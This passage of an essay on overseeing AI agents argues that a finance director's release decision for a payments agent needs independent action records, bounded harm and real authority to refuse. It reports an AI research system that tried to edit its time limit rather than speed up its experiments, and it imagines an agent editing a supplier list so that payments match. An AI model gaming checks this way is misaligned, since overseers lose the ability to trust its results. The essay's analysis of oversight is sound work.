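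One of their examples shows why a good result is not enough evidence for a release decision. Sakana AI built The AI Scientist, a system meant to carry out research by itself. When its experiments exceeded a time limit, it tried to change the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Someone who read only the finished research might never have known. A payments agent could similarly make every payee match the supplier list by editing the list. The finance director therefore needs a record of the agent's actions, made by software the agent does not control.

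Passi and Singh mainly object that companies hold users responsible without giving them the authority or resources to supervise agents well. They want the companies that build and deploy agents to share the responsibility, and to give overseers the time, training and power to act. This is a fair objection to any scheme that makes one person solely responsible, but it applies less to one in which the finance director answers for her decision to release the agent and the developer still answers for defects in it.

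### Conditions for a useful release decision

Release decisions work best for processes that repeat many times in much the same way, because past results then help predict future ones. People must also be able to recognise an error soon after it happens. They usually can with wrong payments, since suppliers complain and bank records show where the money went. If an agent gives bad investment advice, the error can take years to show.

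The possible damage must have a limit that does not depend on anyone noticing a problem in time. If an action could do enormous harm and cannot be undone, a person should examine it separately, with enough time and a way to test it, as the maintainer and the student did with the malicious code in July 2026. This is feasible only if such actions are few. If an agent takes thousands of them a day and no technical limit can contain the harm, neither watching nor a release decision is an adequate safeguard, and the company should not run the agent.

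The person who decides must set the standard before seeing what the agent proposes, get her evidence from somewhere other than the agent, and know the work well enough to question it. She should answer for how she decided. At an error rate of one in 1,000, ten payments will go wrong in an average month however good her decision was, so punishing her for each one would teach her never to release anything. It is reasonable to hold her responsible if she released the agent without a proper test, ignored a bad result or let the sampling lapse.

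She must also be able to refuse, which takes more than formal authority. If the company dismisses its clerks before the trial ends, nobody will be left to make the payments by hand, and she will be under great pressure to release the agent whatever the sample contains. The company would have to keep the old process running until she decides, and keep a way to return to it afterwards.
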